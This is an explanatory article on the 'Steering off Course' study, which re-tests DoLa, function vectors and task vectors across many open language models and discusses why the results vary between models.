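# The "Steering off Course" study: how reliably steering methods work across language models

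## What is steering, and what did the study test?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. People usually change a model's output by rewording the prompt or by retraining the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Steering instead changes the output while the model processes a prompt, without changing the weights. Its main attraction is that it is cheaper than retraining because it needs much less data.

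In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) asked whether three well-known steering methods work on models that the methods' inventors never tried. The five researchers work at the Ohio State University, the University of Washington, the company Fastino AI and the Allen Institute for AI (which develops OLMo, one of the model families in the study). They published the paper at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in Vienna in July 2025. Understanding the study requires a rough idea of what happens inside a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

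### Inside a transformer

A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is just a list of numbers: 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter ("7B") version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, and 8,192 in the 70B versions. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the small model and 80 in the large ones. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At one token position, layer $\ell$ does the following:

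$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, which move information between token positions. $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The heads in a layer run independently and their outputs are added together, so the contribution of a single head can be considered separately. Llama 7B has 1,024 heads. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix, $W_U$, to give every token in the vocabulary a score (a "logit"), and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

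Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where every later layer can read it. Steering is possible because a researcher can add a vector to the stream in the same way. But the later layers may not respond to that vector as the researcher hopes, and two models with different training may respond differently.

The study looks at methods that grew out of two research tools. One is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It applies the output matrix to a middle layer, long before the model itself would do so:

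$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = h_\ell W_U$$

Applying softmax then gives a next-token prediction for every layer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the lens shows how much probability "Paris" would get if the model stopped at layer 10 or layer 20. The lens reads the residual stream without changing it.

The logit lens may miss information that a middle layer holds in a form the output matrix does not pick up. Two years before the ACL paper, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported this problem in models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, for which the logit lens gave no plausible predictions. So there was already reason to doubt that a method built on the lens would carry over from one model to the next.

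The other tool is activation patching, which does intervene. It replaces or adds to the model's activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Da Silva and colleagues write it in a form that covers both cases:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ adds the vector $v$ to the existing stream at strength $\lambda$, while setting $\alpha = 0$ replaces the stream with $v$. Researchers mostly use patching for diagnosis. They copy an activation from one run of the model into another, and if the output changes, that part of the network probably matters for the behaviour they are studying. Steering uses the same operation to change the output deliberately.

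### The three methods, and two that are missing

Two of the three methods are meant to replace few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task before the question. A zero-shot prompt contains none. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, give the example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model can complete with "Yellow" without an instruction to name colours. On the 18 simple tasks in their paper, the models averaged only 10 to 20% accuracy without examples and did far better with them. Information about the task must therefore reach the final token, and it might be possible to extract it as a vector.

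In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) look for a small set of attention heads that carry information about the task from the examples to the answer. They average each head's output over many few-shot prompts and sum the averages to get the function vector. They then add this vector to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt without examples.

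Hendel and colleagues' task vector is the whole hidden state (the residual stream at one layer) at the end of a few-shot prompt. They use it to replace the hidden state at the same layer of a zero-shot prompt.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) to make models produce fewer false statements. It uses the logit lens to get next-token probabilities from an earlier layer, then favours tokens whose probability rises between that layer and the last. The method is based on the theory that factual knowledge enters the prediction in the later layers.

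DoLa also differs from function vectors and task vectors in that it never edits the residual stream. It uses activations that the model would have computed anyway and changes only the output probabilities. The abstract of *Steering off Course* describes steering methods as "enabling targeted modifications to model activations", and only function vectors and task vectors fit that description. DoLa counts as steering in the broader sense of changing the output at run time without retraining. If DoLa fails on a model, the failure is evidence about reading middle layers through the output matrix, but very little evidence about whether adding a vector to the residual stream would work.

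Two other popular methods do not appear in the experiments at all. A difference-in-means vector, or DiffMean, starts from two contrasting sets of prompts, for instance one set with honest answers and one with dishonest answers. It is the average activation on the first set minus the average on the second:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{x \in P^+} h_\ell(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|P^-|}\sum_{x \in P^-} h_\ell(x)$$

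$P^+$ and $P^-$ are the two sets, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, often at the last token. Adding the vector should push the model towards honesty, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The patching formula uses $\alpha = 1$ here, as it does for a function vector, but a function vector is an average over selected heads, with no contrasting set to subtract.

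Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention (ITI) in 2023. It uses linear classifiers to find attention heads whose outputs separate true answers from false ones, then shifts those outputs along the directions linked to truthful answers while the model generates text. Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with ITI on Llama 7B.

DiffMean and ITI are both part of representation engineering, the wider programme of reading and controlling a model through directions in its activations that stand for concepts such as honesty. The name comes from a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. Da Silva and colleagues cite both the ITI paper and Zou et al.'s paper, and list the latter among the works that report on too few models. But they did not test DiffMean, ITI or any other vector for a concept like honesty, so any implications of their results for those methods have to be inferred.

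### The complaint about too few models

"Steering off Course" was written to address what it calls a "generalization blind spot". Most steering papers report results on a handful of models, and readers then assume the method works on language models in general.

Chuang and colleagues ran their main DoLa experiments on the first generation of Llama, at 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B. Their appendices add MPT-7B, where DoLa improved results on most datasets, and the much smaller GPT-2 Medium, where it did not help. *Steering off Course* is therefore not quite right to describe the Llama models as the only ones with DoLa results. Todd and colleagues used five models: GPT-J 6B, GPT-NeoX 20B, and Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. Hendel and colleagues used seven: the first Llama at 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J 6B, and Pythia at 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B.

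"A handful" is fair, though it slightly understates the number of models in the task vector paper. The narrowness of the lists seems a bigger problem than their length. Every model on them dates from 2023 or earlier. All are base models, without the further training to follow instructions (post-training) that the models most people use have had.

Other researchers had found steering unreliable before, but they mostly looked at variation within a model or two. Da Silva and colleagues consider the closest earlier work to be *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* by Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), which compared function vectors with a second kind of vector on two mid-sized models and found that success depended on the type of task. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) collects further problems from the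 literature. A vector that helps on average often does nothing or has the opposite effect on individual samples, and steering doesn't work at all for some behaviours. These findings concern which prompts and behaviours can be steered, whereas Da Silva and colleagues kept a fixed set of tasks and varied the model.

### What "up to 36 models" means

The abstract speaks of "up to 36 models belonging to 14 families". Only function vectors got the full 36.

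| Method | Models in the original paper | Models in *Steering off Course* | Of these, new to the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | 4, plus 2 in appendices | 10 | 9 |
| Function vectors | 5 | 36 | 32 |
| Task vectors | 7 | 29 | 26 |

"Steering off Course" counts 14 model families: GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5, OLMo, OLMo 2, Amber and Falcon 3. This count is generous, since it treats four generations of Llama as separate families, though it treats two versions of Mistral as one. The models come from eight developers, so the sample is less varied than "14 families" suggests, but still far more varied than any in the original papers.

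The paper gives the models' size range as 1.5B to 70B parameters, though the largest, Qwen 2 72B, is slightly over. Of the 36 models, 27 have fewer than 13B parameters. There are 25 base models and 11 post-trained ones, and the set includes the base version of each post-trained model. This allows a comparison of the same model before and after instruction training, which none of the original papers made.

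For task vectors, the number of models drops to 29. The study left out all four Gemma 2 models and all three OLMo 2 models because HuggingFace's library, which researchers commonly use to run open models, had changed how it handles caching and tokenization between versions. The exclusions had nothing to do with how well task vectors work, but it is unfortunate that the results include no models from the Gemma 2 family, because Gemma 2 9B was the model whose internal behaviour looked least like the others'.

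The study tested DoLa on ten models: Llama 1 7B, Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B, Mistral v0.1 7B, OLMo 7B, and Qwen 2 7B and 72B. All ten are base models, so the study compares base and post-trained versions only for the two vector methods. The two Llama 3 models are not among the 36, so the experiments cover 38 models in total.

The study used simple tests: two multiple-choice benchmarks of factual accuracy for DoLa, and 11 word-pair tasks, such as giving a country's capital or translating a word, for the vector methods. "Steering off Course" tuned each method to each model and reported the best setting found, which should favour the methods. Most of the computing went into the function vector experiments, which the paper estimates took roughly 1,050 GPU-hours. That is modest for 36 models, which suggests that computing needs alone do not explain why earlier papers tested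 so few.

All the models are open, since the experiments need access to a model's internals, and none is newer than 2024. Each of the three methods worked well on some of these models but, even with tuning, failed to improve others or made them worse. The authors conclude that the methods rest on flawed assumptions about how transformers work inside, but they could not establish why some models are steerable and others are not.

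## Does DoLa make models more accurate beyond the first Llama models?

Judging by the ten models that Da Silva and colleagues tried, DoLa mostly does not improve accuracy beyond the first Llama models. On a test of common misconceptions, only Llama 1 7B and Pythia 6.9B clearly improved, and Pythia did worse on a second test. Some of the gain in the original DoLa paper came from a scoring choice that favours long answers. Later researchers have found gains on newer models, but mainly on tests that Da Silva and colleagues did not use.

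### How DoLa chooses a token

Chuang and colleagues first noticed that the middle layers of Llama 7B already gave almost the same prediction as the last layer when the next word was an easy one such as "was" or "the", but that the prediction kept changing until the last few layers when the next word was a name or a date. They then ran the model on a dataset with labelled names and looked for the layer whose prediction differed most from the final one. This was layer 20 or higher for 59% of the tokens in names and 22% of other tokens. They took this as support for the idea behind DoLa, that the later layers add factual knowledge.

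DoLa repeats the same steps for every token. The logit lens turns each candidate layer $j$ into a next-token distribution $q_j$, and the last layer gives the model's ordinary distribution, $q_N$. The candidates $\mathcal{J}$ are the even-numbered layers in one part of the model, for example the upper half. DoLa picks the candidate that differs most from the last layer:

$$M = \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j)$$

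JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averages how far each of them lies from their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}$$

DoLa then scores each token by how much its probability has grown between layer $M$ and the last layer:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

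A softmax over $F$ gives DoLa's probabilities. The condition in the first line is the plausibility filter. It removes every token whose final probability is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.1. (Da Silva and colleagues' version of the formula has the earlier layer's probability on the left of the condition. This is probably a slip, since their text describes the original rule.)

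Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Washington State and the model would normally give the wrong answer, Seattle. The numbers here are invented:

| Token | Layer 16 | Last layer | Ratio | DoLa probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.89 |
| pizza | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose the only other candidate is layer 24, which gives Seattle 0.50 and Olympia 0.25. If we treat all the remaining tokens as one, the divergence from the last layer is 0.14 for layer 16 and 0.03 for layer 24, so DoLa picks layer 16. The filter's cutoff is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, which removes "pizza". Without the filter, "pizza" would have won because its tiny probability grew twentyfold. Only Seattle and Olympia remain, with ratios of 1 and 8, so DoLa answers Olympia.

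### The tests on ten models

Both papers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as how long to wait before reporting someone missing. In the multiple-choice version the model doesn't write anything. The researchers calculate how much probability it gives to each of the listed answers, and report three scores:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the one correct answer gets the highest score.
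- MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to correct answers, when there are several.
- MC3 measures whether the model ranks the correct answers above the wrong ones.

The second test was FACTOR News, in which a model has to prefer the one true continuation of a news passage over false ones.

Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised Llama 7B's score from 0.26 to 0.32 on MC1, from 0.41 to 0.64 on MC2 and from 58% to 62% on FACTOR News. For the three larger Llama models, MC2 scores rose by 13 to 22 percentage points, but MC1 scores hardly changed and fell slightly at 33B.

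Da Silva and colleagues tuned DoLa for each model in two steps. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, they tried four ranges of candidate layers: the lower, middle and upper half and the whole stack for small models, and the four quarters for large ones. They kept the best range and tried six values of $\alpha$, from 0 (no filter) to 0.9. These are the best results, each with the plain model's score first:

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR News |
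|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67% → 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85% → 86% |
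| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83% → 82% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69% → 68% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82% → 82% |

With 817 questions, the standard error of an MC1 score is about 1.6 percentage points, so a change of a point or two is weak evidence of a real effect. The drop for Qwen 2 72B is larger, but its MC2 score overstates the harm because Da Silva and colleagues chose the settings by MC1 and so used an $\alpha$ of 0.5. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, MC2 would have been 0.60 and MC1 only a point lower.

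On TruthfulQA, DoLa did best with the filter off ($\alpha$ = 0) for seven of the ten models. One likely reason is that the filter can rule out a correct answer because of a single unusual word. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, even Llama 1 7B scored only 0.25 on MC1, slightly below its score without DoLa. Chuang and colleagues say they used 0.1 and got 0.32, and neither paper explains the mismatch. Pythia also needed the filter off to gain on TruthfulQA, but the same setting cut its accuracy on FACTOR News from 51% to 28%. Chuang and colleagues saw a similar drop with GPT-2 Medium, from 41% to 22%.

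The study's tables contain some errors. Qwen 2 7B has a baseline MC1 of 0.39 in the main results, which means DoLa hurts it, but 0.355 in an appendix, which would mean DoLa helps. The appendix's baseline figures for all three scores are identical to DoLa's results with the lower half of the layers, which suggests that someone copied the wrong column. The main table is probably right. The baselines for the two 70B Llama models also differ between the tables, but DoLa doesn't raise MC1 for either model under either set of figures.

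The tuning is another weakness. Da Silva and colleagues picked their settings using the same scores they reported, whereas Chuang and colleagues picked the layer range on one half of the questions and tested it on the other. Reusing the scores biases the results in DoLa's favor, which makes its failure on most models more convincing. But Da Silva and colleagues compared layer ranges only at $\alpha$ = 0.1, so they may have missed better combinations of layer range and $\alpha$.

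### A scoring choice that rewards long answers

Researchers usually score an answer of several tokens by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total. For TruthfulQA, however, Chuang and colleagues skipped the softmax and added up the raw scores $F$, which are log ratios. Da Silva and colleagues found that these scores came out positive, so every extra token raises the total.

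If a short wrong answer has three tokens that score 2 each, and a long correct answer has eight tokens that score 1 each, the raw totals are 6 and 8. The long answer scores higher even though each of its tokens did worse. The softmax would subtract the same amount from every token's score at a given position. If that amount is 3 at every position, the totals become 3 × (2 − 3) = −3 and 8 × (1 − 3) = −16, and the short answer scores higher. On some TruthfulQA questions the correct answer is the longest, so a preference for length looks like better knowledge of facts.

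Da Silva and colleagues tested this by adding a length bias to the plain model, without using DoLa at all. They shifted its final logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each and skipped the softmax. For Llama 1 7B the MC2 scores were:

| Scoring method | MC2 |
|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.41 |
| DoLa with softmax | 0.52 |
| DoLa without softmax | 0.62 |
| Plain model with added length bias | 0.62 |

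On MC1, each of the ten models scored higher in its plain form with the length bias than with DoLa without softmax. This is strong evidence that the unnormalised scores are a poor measure of factual accuracy.

Chuang and colleagues report both versions for Llama 7B in an appendix and explain that they left out the softmax because the scores were higher. In their figures, half of the MC2 gain and nearly all of the MC1 gain remain when the softmax is put back. They say they skipped it only for multiple-choice TruthfulQA, so the flaw should not affect their results on FACTOR or on open-ended questions. Da Silva and colleagues re-tested only the smallest Llama 1 model. Length bias could account for more of the gain at 13B, 33B and 65B, where MC2 rose sharply while MC1 stayed about the same.

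### Why most models do not respond

Da Silva and colleagues blame DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through each model. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. Earlier layers therefore give both answers a low probability, so dividing by those probabilities does little to separate the answers.

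Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a similar pattern in Mistral 7B. Among answers that the model gave with at least 95% confidence, both right and wrong ones settled only in the last 15% of the layers. But a simultaneous rise can't be the whole explanation, because Da Silva and colleagues describe it in all the models they plotted, and DoLa helped two of those on TruthfulQA.

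Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a more specific explanation in *PruneCD*. They measured the entropy (how evenly probability is spread) of DoLa's earlier-layer predictions on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It averaged 11.75, against 1.37 for the full model. The maximum for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76, so the earlier layer gave practically every token the same probability. DoLa divides the full model's probabilities by the earlier layer's, and dividing by a constant doesn't change their relative sizes, so DoLa returns the model's own distribution, minus whatever the filter removes. This would explain why, with the filter off, Mistral and OLMo got exactly the same MC1 scores with DoLa as without it.

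The rule for choosing a layer seems to make this worse, since a flat distribution is very different from a confident one. Yu and colleagues found that the rule nearly always picked the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 in the upper half of the model and layer 0 in the lower half. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports that on TruthfulQA the rule chose layer 16 in over 80% of cases for Llama 1 7B, the model on which DoLa works best. The choice therefore varies much less than Chuang and colleagues intended.

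Comparing a model with a weaker version of itself may still be a good idea. Yu and colleagues made the weaker version by skipping a few middle layers and running the rest as usual. Their method raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 77% to 81% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while DoLa reached 78%. DoLa's weakness may come more from reading a middle layer through the output matrix than from the comparison itself.

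None of this explains why models differ. Da Silva and colleagues tested whether the cause was two-stage pretraining, in which developers finish with higher-quality text at a lower learning rate. They compared OLMo checkpoints from the end of each stage and found no significant difference. The late, simultaneous rise was already present after 100 billion tokens, less than 4% of OLMo's training. They caution that results from one model aren't conclusive. However, DoLa also fails on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral v0.1, which they list as trained in a single stage, and this too counts against the hypothesis.

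### Newer models and open-ended answers

Sakai and colleagues report gains from DoLa that conflict with the re-test. Mistral v0.1 7B's MC1 score rose from 0.31 to 0.35, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.32 to 0.36. The researchers followed Chuang and colleagues' protocol but do not say whether they applied the softmax. If they left it out, length bias could explain at least part of the difference from the re-test.

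Their FACTOR results are harder to dismiss. On the News questions, they agree with those of Da Silva and colleagues, as Mistral's score did not change and Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.3 points. But on the Wikipedia questions, which the re-test did not include, Mistral rose from 60.6% to 64.6%, Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9% to 67.4% and Llama 3.2 3B from 56.5% to 61.6%. DoLa can therefore help some newer models on some material. It can also make a model much less accurate, as with Gemma 2 2B, which fell from 67.7% to 46.5% on the News questions.

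The re-test also left out open-ended generation, in which the model writes its own answer, because the standard evaluation relied on a GPT-3 judge that OpenAI no longer offers. This is a significant gap, because some of DoLa's best original results were on open-ended generation. For MPT-7B, the non-Llama model in Chuang and colleagues' appendix, DoLa raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 37% to 53%, but raised the FACTOR News score by only about a point.

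Yu and colleagues filled part of the gap with open judge models. With DoLa, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's truthful answers fell from 89% to 79% of the total, but its informative answers rose from 42% to 66%, so the combined score rose by 15 points. The prompt tells the model to answer "I have no comment" unless it is certain, and such a reply counts as truthful but uninformative. DoLa seems to have made the model answer more often, and the extra answers were not always true. In the original results for Llama 33B, truthfulness also fell, from 63% to 56%, and the combined score rose because the model declined to answer far less often.

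Some of DoLa's apparent gains may come from the filter alone. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared DoLa with a version that keeps the plausibility filter but doesn't compare layers, using three newer base models and five benchmarks. The filter alone beat both the early-layer and late-layer versions of DoLa in 10 of the 15 cases, including every test on GSM8K and on two sets of trivia-style questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored 43% on GSM8K with plain sampling, 46% with DoLa and 48% with the filter. Little of the gain over plain sampling comes from comparing layers, though some may come from the repetition penalty, which every method except plain sampling used.

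DoLa is especially limited when a model is confidently wrong. Huang and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where it cut the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence from 324 to 297. The reduction was only 8%, though it was the best result among five methods that need no retraining. The filter makes a small effect likely because, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, no other token can pass once the top token has more than about 91% of the probability. DoLa then has to choose the same token as the plain model.

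## Can function vectors and task vectors replace worked examples in the prompt?

Function vectors and task vectors can sometimes replace worked examples. After extensive tuning, function vectors recovered at least 90% of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples in about half of the model-task pairs that Da Silva and colleagues tried, and task vectors did so in about a third. The original papers had already reported weak results on some tasks, so these results contradict them less than they first appear to. The large differences between similar models are more surprising, and no one has yet explained them.

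### Building the two vectors

Take the task of naming a country's capital. To build a function vector, Todd and colleagues write 100 prompts that each contain ten solved examples (France and Paris, Kenya and Nairobi, and so on) followed by a new country. They run the model on all of them, record what each attention head outputs at the last token, and average the outputs for each head:

$$\bar a_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

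$P$ is the set of prompts and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$.

Most heads have little to do with the task, so the next step is to find those that do. Todd and colleagues shuffle the answers in the examples, so that France might come with Nairobi and Kenya with Lima. The examples no longer reveal the task, and the correct capital becomes less probable. The researchers then replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measure how far the probability of the correct answer $y$ recovers:

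$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability of $y$ on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If one head raises the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.10 to 0.14, its effect on that prompt is 0.04. Single heads rarely have a much larger effect. The most influential head in GPT-J had an average effect of about 0.05.

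Todd and colleagues average each head's effect over many tasks, so the same list of heads serves for all of them. They take the top $n$ heads, $A_n$, and sum their average outputs on the capitals task. The sum is the function vector, which they add to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contains only the new country:

$$v = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A_n} \bar a_{\ell j}, \qquad h_k \leftarrow h_k + \lambda v$$

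In the original method the strength $\lambda$ is 1, and the layer $k$ is about a third of the way through the model.

A task vector takes much less work. Hendel and colleagues write a prompt such as "France → Paris, Kenya → Nairobi, Peru →" and copy the hidden state of the last arrow at layer $k$. They then run the model on "Japan →" and overwrite the arrow's hidden state at the same layer:

$$v = h_k(S, x'), \qquad h_k(x) \leftarrow v$$

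$S$ is the set of examples, $x'$ is the dummy query (Peru) and $x$ is the real one (Japan). The dummy keeps information about the real query out of the vector. Overwriting the arrow leaves Japan at its own position in the prompt, where later attention heads can still read it.

There is good evidence that the copied state encodes the task. When Hendel and colleagues gave a model past-tense examples but inserted a vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

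### The re-test

Da Silva and colleagues chose 11 word-pair tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and French, Spanish, German and Italian. They count only nine tasks for function vectors in their estimate of computing time, perhaps because Todd and colleagues' datasets don't include Italian.

"Steering off Course" tested each function vector on 50 word pairs per task, trying every layer, eight head counts from 2 to 1,024 and eight strengths from 0.5 to 64. The strength matters because a sum over a few heads can be tiny compared with the residual stream. The only setting to tune for a task vector is the layer.

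The main measure is performance recovery, at the best setting found:

$$\text{peak recovery} = \max_{k,\,n,\,\lambda} \; \frac{\text{zero-shot accuracy with the vector}}{\text{5-shot accuracy}}$$

If a model gets 80% of the capitals right with five examples, a recovery of 0.90 means 72% with the vector and no examples, and 0.50 means 40%. (The formula in the study's appendix divides separately for each word, which would mean dividing by zero whenever the model fails with examples. The main text describes the ratio of accuracies above.)

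The study reports the share of model-task pairs that passed each of four thresholds:

| Method | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Searching over head counts and strengths raised function vectors from 20% to 52% at the 0.90 threshold, which means many of the failures at default settings were due to poor tuning. Task vectors beat function vectors at every threshold when both used default settings, so they are the better choice without a large search.

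Size also seems to help task vectors. They "worked decently", in the authors' words, on all seven models tested that had 13B parameters or more. But the task vector test left out Gemma 2 27B, on which function vectors did especially poorly, so the pattern may not hold for every large model. Results varied widely among small models. GPT-J recovered performance well on all the tasks, while Qwen 2 7B failed on many of them.

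The 0.50 threshold is easier to pass than it looks, because the measure doesn't subtract the accuracy the model reaches without examples or a vector. In Hendel and colleagues' results, Pythia 2.8B got 37% of antonyms right with neither and 76% with examples, which is a ratio of 0.49 before any vector is added.

As with DoLa, choosing the settings by the reported scores inflates the results. The effect is probably larger here, because the full search for function vectors covers about 2,000 settings for a 32-layer model (over 5,000 for an 80-layer one) and each score is based on only 50 words. A setting with a true accuracy of 65% has about a one in five chance of scoring 72% or more on 50 words. The settings aren't independent, since neighbouring layers tend to behave alike, but the best score among so many will usually be higher than that setting's true accuracy, so the 52% is probably too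 high.

Tuning also makes function vectors much less practical. For each task, building a vector and searching for its settings took over two hours on a small model and six and a half on a large one. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, so a setting that works for one may fail for another. The search needs solved word pairs to score the settings, and someone who has those can put five of them in the prompt instead. A vector would be worthwhile only if the same task came up so often that shorter prompts saved a lot of computing.

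### How far the original results differ

The "default" row isn't quite the method that Todd and colleagues published. They used more heads for larger models, at roughly 2 to 3% of the total:

| Model | Total heads | Todd and colleagues | Default in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 448 | 10 | 2 or 16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2 or 16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 2 or 16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2 or 64 |

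For Llama 2 13B, the default allows less than a third of the original number of heads. The 20% figure may therefore understate how well the published recipe works, although the re-test did pick the best layer for each model and task. The full search is the fairer comparison because it includes head counts close to the original.

Todd and colleagues reported only partial recovery. Across six tasks, their function vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8% to 84% in Llama 2 70B. They scored only queries that the model had already answered correctly with ten examples, so these figures are shares of few-shot performance. GPT-J's scores ranged from about 20% for past tenses to 83% for capitals, so none of the six tasks would have passed the 0.90 threshold. They also noted weak English-to-French results in GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B. Many models in the re-test also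 did badly at translation out of English.

Todd and colleagues found almost the same accuracies when they repeated the GPT-J tests without limiting them to queries that the model could already answer. The filter therefore did little to inflate those results. Their main aim was to explain how models learn from examples. For that purpose, a rise in accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% is strong evidence that the vector encodes the task, even though the vector would be a poor substitute for the examples.

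Hendel and colleagues reported that task vectors kept 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy on average, but some tasks fell below that range. On English-to-French translation, Pythia 2.8B scored 28% with the vector and 60% with examples.

Seven tasks from the original task vector study also appear in the re-test. Recovery calculated from the published scores for the original three Llama and three Pythia models is at least 0.90 in 18 of 42 cases (43%), compared with 35% in the re-test. The gap is much wider at the 0.75 threshold, with 83% in the original study and 54% in the re-test. Task vectors did not fully replace examples in the original study either, but they fell far short more often on the re-test's wider set of models.

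### Do a few heads carry the task?

On the capitals task, GPT-J fits the assumption behind function vectors well. A vector built from only 2 of its 448 heads came close to its best performance. On the same task, Mistral v0.3 7B needed at least 128 of its 1,024 heads before the vector worked at all (the next lower count tested was 64), and performance kept improving up to 512 heads. The search also varied the vector's strength, so weak vectors are unlikely to explain the difference.

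The effect of using more heads also depends on the task. Antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation into English mostly worked best with few heads, while translation out of English improved with 64 or 128.

Yin and Steinhardt found more support for the assumption in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They disabled heads in 12 models of up to 7B parameters by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks. Disabling the heads with the largest causal effects, called function vector heads, reduced few-shot accuracy the most, especially in the larger models. They also disabled induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In models above 1B parameters, this did little more harm than disabling random heads, as long as the top function vector heads stayed in place.

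In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) likewise found that only a few attention heads had a measurable causal effect in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two of the model families in the re-test.

These findings are compatible with the Mistral result. Disabling a head tests whether the model needs it when the prompt contains examples. A function vector has to work without the examples, so its heads must also be sufficient, which is a harder test. Yin and Steinhardt did add function vectors back and recovered most of the accuracy in nearly every model, but their prompts contained shuffled examples, which still show the model what kind of answer to give. In Todd and colleagues' results, the same vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy to 91% on shuffled prompts but only to 57.5% on prompts with no examples.

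Ranking heads by an average over tasks, as Todd and colleagues do, may be part of the problem. Da Silva and colleagues found that a few heads stood out across all tasks in GPT-J, but that different heads mattered for different tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. Heads that matter for one task could therefore rank low overall, and a vector would then need many heads to include the right ones, even if only a few affect that task.

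### Why do some models respond and others not?

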